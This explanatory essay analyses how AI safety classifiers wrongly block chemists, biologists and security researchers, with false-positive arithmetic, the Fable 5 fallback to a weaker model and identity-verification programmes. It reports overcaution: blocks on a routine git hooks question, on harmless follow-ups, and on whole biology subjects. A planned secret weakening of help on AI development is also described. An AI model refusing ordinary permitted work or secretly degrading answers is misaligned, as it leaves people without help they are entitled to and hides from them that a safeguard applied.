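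OpenAI has since added classifiers that read a model's activations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company introduced them with GPT-5.6 to detect cybersecurity misuse, and built on those safeguards for its next model, Astra. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

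## Who is still blocked by mistake when the average rate is low?

People whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier looks for, such as chemists, biologists and security professionals, are blocked by mistake most often. The 2025 constitutional classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points but blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations in a separate test. A more capable classifier can probably avoid many of these mistakes. But it can't tell a researcher from an attacker when both send the same words, so developers have begun to check who is asking.

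The average can stay low because the affected groups are small. Suppose a group sends a share w of all harmless traffic, and the classifier wrongly flags the group at a rate F₁ and everyone else at a rate F₂. The average is

F = w · F₁ + (1 − w) · F₂

If chemists send 1% of the traffic, a 3.4% false-positive rate for them adds only 0.034 percentage points to the average. In an extreme case, a classifier could block every request from a group that sends 0.05% of the traffic and block nobody else. Its average would be 0.05%, the same as for Anthropic's 2026 system.

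### Chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search WildChat for chemistry requests. They kept those it identified with at least 99% confidence, then sampled 500 single questions and 500 longer conversations. The guarded model refused 3.6% of these by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, or 34 conversations. That increase is about nine times the one on general traffic. Claude selected conversations only by subject, so a few of the 34 may have asked for something the rules restrict. Sharma and colleagues consider the increase relatively moderate.

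The false-positive rate was much higher for advanced chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which tests science at PhD level. If the errors were independent, a chemist who asked five such PhD-level questions a day would have at least one blocked on about 78% of days.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how these rates changed with classifier size while holding protection fixed, which their main experiment on size did not do. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from the two benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the high GPQA rate is mainly due to a lack of capability, which larger classifiers could overcome. This is plausible, because a classifier has to understand advanced chemistry to tell a difficult exam question from one about weapons.

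The comparison fixed "robustness" at 20%, which presumably means that each classifier caught 20% of the attacks. A provider would want to catch far more, which would require a lower threshold, and the benefit of a larger model could be larger or smaller there. Like the other results on size, these results appear only in a chart.

In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues also found that their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than two separate classifiers did, even though all three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They mention this in one sentence and give no figure. Because the final system relies heavily on the probe, scientists may be blocked more often than the 0.05% average suggests, unless the second classifier corrects most of the probe's mistakes.

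### Fifty requests a day

Frequent users have more chances to be blocked. If each of n harmless requests has an independent chance F of being flagged, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

The table applies this to someone who makes 50 requests a day. The middle row treats the 3.4% measured on chemistry conversations as a rate per request.

| False-positive rate | Chance of at least one block in a day | Chance over 20 days | Expected blocks over 20 days |
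|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 3.4% | 82% | nearly 100% | 34 |
| 5% | 92% | nearly 100% | 50 |

A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that wrongly flags one will often flag others. This doesn't change the expected number of wrongful blocks, but it concentrates them on fewer people. Suppose 10,000 people each make 50 requests in a day, and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. The classifier should wrongly block about 250 requests. If errors were independent, nearly 250 people would each have one request blocked. If the classifier always treated all of a person's requests alike, about five people would have all 50 blocked.

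### What happens to a flagged question

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic said in its launch post that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any flagged request, and that the system would tell the user. Opus 5 later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic argues that an answer from the weaker model is far better for the user than a refusal.

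The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% because it counts sessions instead of requests, covers much broader subjects, and includes requests that Anthropic intended to catch. The launch post doesn't separate those requests from mistakes.

The 5% average is also a poor guide to a biologist's experience, because Fable initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. In the same post, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Outside researchers who used Fable had to do such work with the weaker model, which might still have provided some of the same benefit.

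Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch drew complaints from AI researchers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the basic choice. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards, so users would realistically have been using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. By this argument, biologists were no worse off than before the launch, but they gained much less than other users. Mowshowitz also urged Anthropic to reduce the 5% rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

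Mowshowitz was more critical of a separate safeguard against helping to develop advanced AI models. He writes that Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable's help on such work without telling the user, but dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after complaints. Users who don't know a safeguard was applied can't report it as a false positive.

jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises Fable's system card, puts the share of traffic affected by that safeguard at about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, it would affect about 3%.

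The August retraining that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% mainly helped clinicians and people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. It did little for people whose work depended most on virology, toxicology or molecular design, which Anthropic acknowledged still triggered the fallback. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

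Many of those remaining blocks don't count as false positives. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. The biology classifier is intended to block professional research that could also help someone make a weapon, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question can count as a correct flag. The researcher would still be unable to use the model even if the false-positive rate under this definition fell to zero.

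A more capable guarded model can lead to more blocking. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at it. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Security professionals and verified access

Security professionals had complained about blocks before Fable's release. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings for git hooks. Hooks are commands that git, a widely used program for tracking code changes, runs automatically. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Hooks can also run an attacker's code, which may explain the flag, but programmers use them every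 day.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that earlier messages could cause the system to reject a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to restart the session. One researcher called this "absolutely obnoxious". The independence assumed in the table above also doesn't hold for such blocks, because one flag makes the next more likely.

Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards might flag some legitimate defensive work and offered a form, *Cyber Use Case*, for requesting an adjustment. But a user reported in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that Anthropic had told him to apply through Cursor and he couldn't find a way to do that. Cursor replied that it was working on access and would offer it to enterprise customers first.

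Approval lifts only some restrictions. According to the security company Cycode, which joined the programme, members can get approval for work that Anthropic calls "high-risk dual-use", such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a system, but not for prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. If a classifier still blocks work that a member's approval covers, the member can report it. In an email to one member, Anthropic (2026) promised to review the block and use the feedback to improve the safeguards.

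By October 2026, this had grown into a programme with three levels of access, described on the help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
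| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, developing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

Individuals must provide government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Classifiers may still block permitted work by approved members.

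The programme requires a paid plan, so a student with a free account can't join. As an individual, a freelance penetration tester (someone hired to break into systems to test them) can get only the lowest level of access. An earlier version of the page lists further reasons for denying an organisation access, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk of passing capabilities on to military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, so an organisation could be turned down even if its own requests were harmless.

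For biology, Anthropic first planned to give a small number of researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards. It later introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards.

### When the researcher and the attacker ask the same thing

A vaccine developer and someone planning a biological attack may both ask how to grow a virus. If they use the same words, a classifier that reads only the text must give both requests the same score, however capable it is. Anthropic's launch post makes this argument about biology and cybersecurity. Its August post gives the examples of live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

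A simple model shows how this limits even a perfect reader. Let a be the share of harmful requests whose wording legitimate users also send, and let b be the share of harmless requests with such wording. Assume that attackers and legitimate users send each of these shared wordings in the same proportions. The classifier can catch all the other harmful requests, a share of 1 − a, without any false positives. To reach a higher recall R, it has to block some of the shared wordings, and its false-positive rate is then at least

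F = b · (R − (1 − a)) / a

Suppose 20% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones use wording found in both groups. A perfect classifier could reach 80% recall without blocking anyone by mistake. To reach 95%, it would have to block 75% of the requests with shared wording, for a false-positive rate of 0.075%. A larger classifier can't lower that rate without losing recall. Only users who send such requests are blocked by mistake. If such requests made up 30% of a virologist's harmless requests, the virologist's false-positive rate would be 22.5%.

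Attackers can make mistaken blocks more common by imitating researchers. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

Whether to block a wording that both researchers and attackers use depends on how the harm prevented compares with the help researchers lose. If 1,000 researchers send a request for every attacker who does, blocking it makes sense only if stopping the attacker is worth more than 1,000 researchers' lost answers. Anthropic defended its original block on almost all biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. A more capable guarded model may increase the possible harm, so a provider could have reason to start blocking a question it used to allow. Each researcher loses less if the provider passes the question to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which also makes broad blocking easier to justify.

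It is uncertain how many of today's false positives result from this limit. The GPQA results suggest that many don't, because larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the same questions. A better classifier might also have handled Helton's question about git hooks. The remaining fallbacks in virology and toxicology are more likely to reflect the limit, because Anthropic blocks those subjects deliberately and plans to reopen them by verifying users.

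The limit applies only to what the classifier can read. Additional context changes the odds that a request comes from an attacker:

new odds = old odds × P(context | attacker) / P(context | researcher)

Suppose that, among people who send the same text, there is one attacker for every 1,000 researchers. If an identity check passes 80% of these researchers but only 0.8% of these attackers, the group that passes has one attacker for every 100,000 researchers. A provider could then answer a question for verified users that it blocks for everyone else.

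The rest of the conversation is the easiest context to obtain, and a more capable classifier might use it better, for example by recognising that a question fits a long, coherent research project. But an attacker can claim to be a vaccine researcher, so a stated purpose is weak evidence. Context can also cause mistakes when an earlier message looked suspicious, as in the complaints about follow-up questions.

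An account's history is harder to fake, but the provider has to keep records to use it. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for its Mythos-class models partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Customers who do confidential work may not want their conversations stored. The original *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations whose agreements prevented Anthropic from retaining their data, though the later programme made some exceptions.

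Verified access uses information from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and Mythos only through access programmes, so whether a question gets an answer can depend entirely on who asks. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's system blocked a researcher one morning and the company approved him within three hours. The newsletter considered the block correct because the system had no information about the researcher when he first asked. It had the impression that approval depended on public work, such as published findings, conference talks or a security firm with customers.

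PiunikaWeb quotes Tim Becker's argument that serious attackers run models on their own computers, where Anthropic's classifiers have no effect. If so, nearly everyone who sends a suspicious request to Claude is legitimate, and blocking them prevents little harm. The argument is weaker for a model that can do things attackers' own models can't, which is Anthropic's reason for guarding Fable so broadly in biology.

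Verification can also leave some legitimate users worse off. In the example above, 20% of researchers fail the identity check, perhaps because they lack published work or the right documents. Nearly all attackers fail it too, so the odds that someone who fails is an attacker are about 1 to 200, up from 1 to 1,000 before the check. A provider using those odds would have reason to treat unverified researchers more strictly than before, including students and independent researchers who don't yet have a public record.
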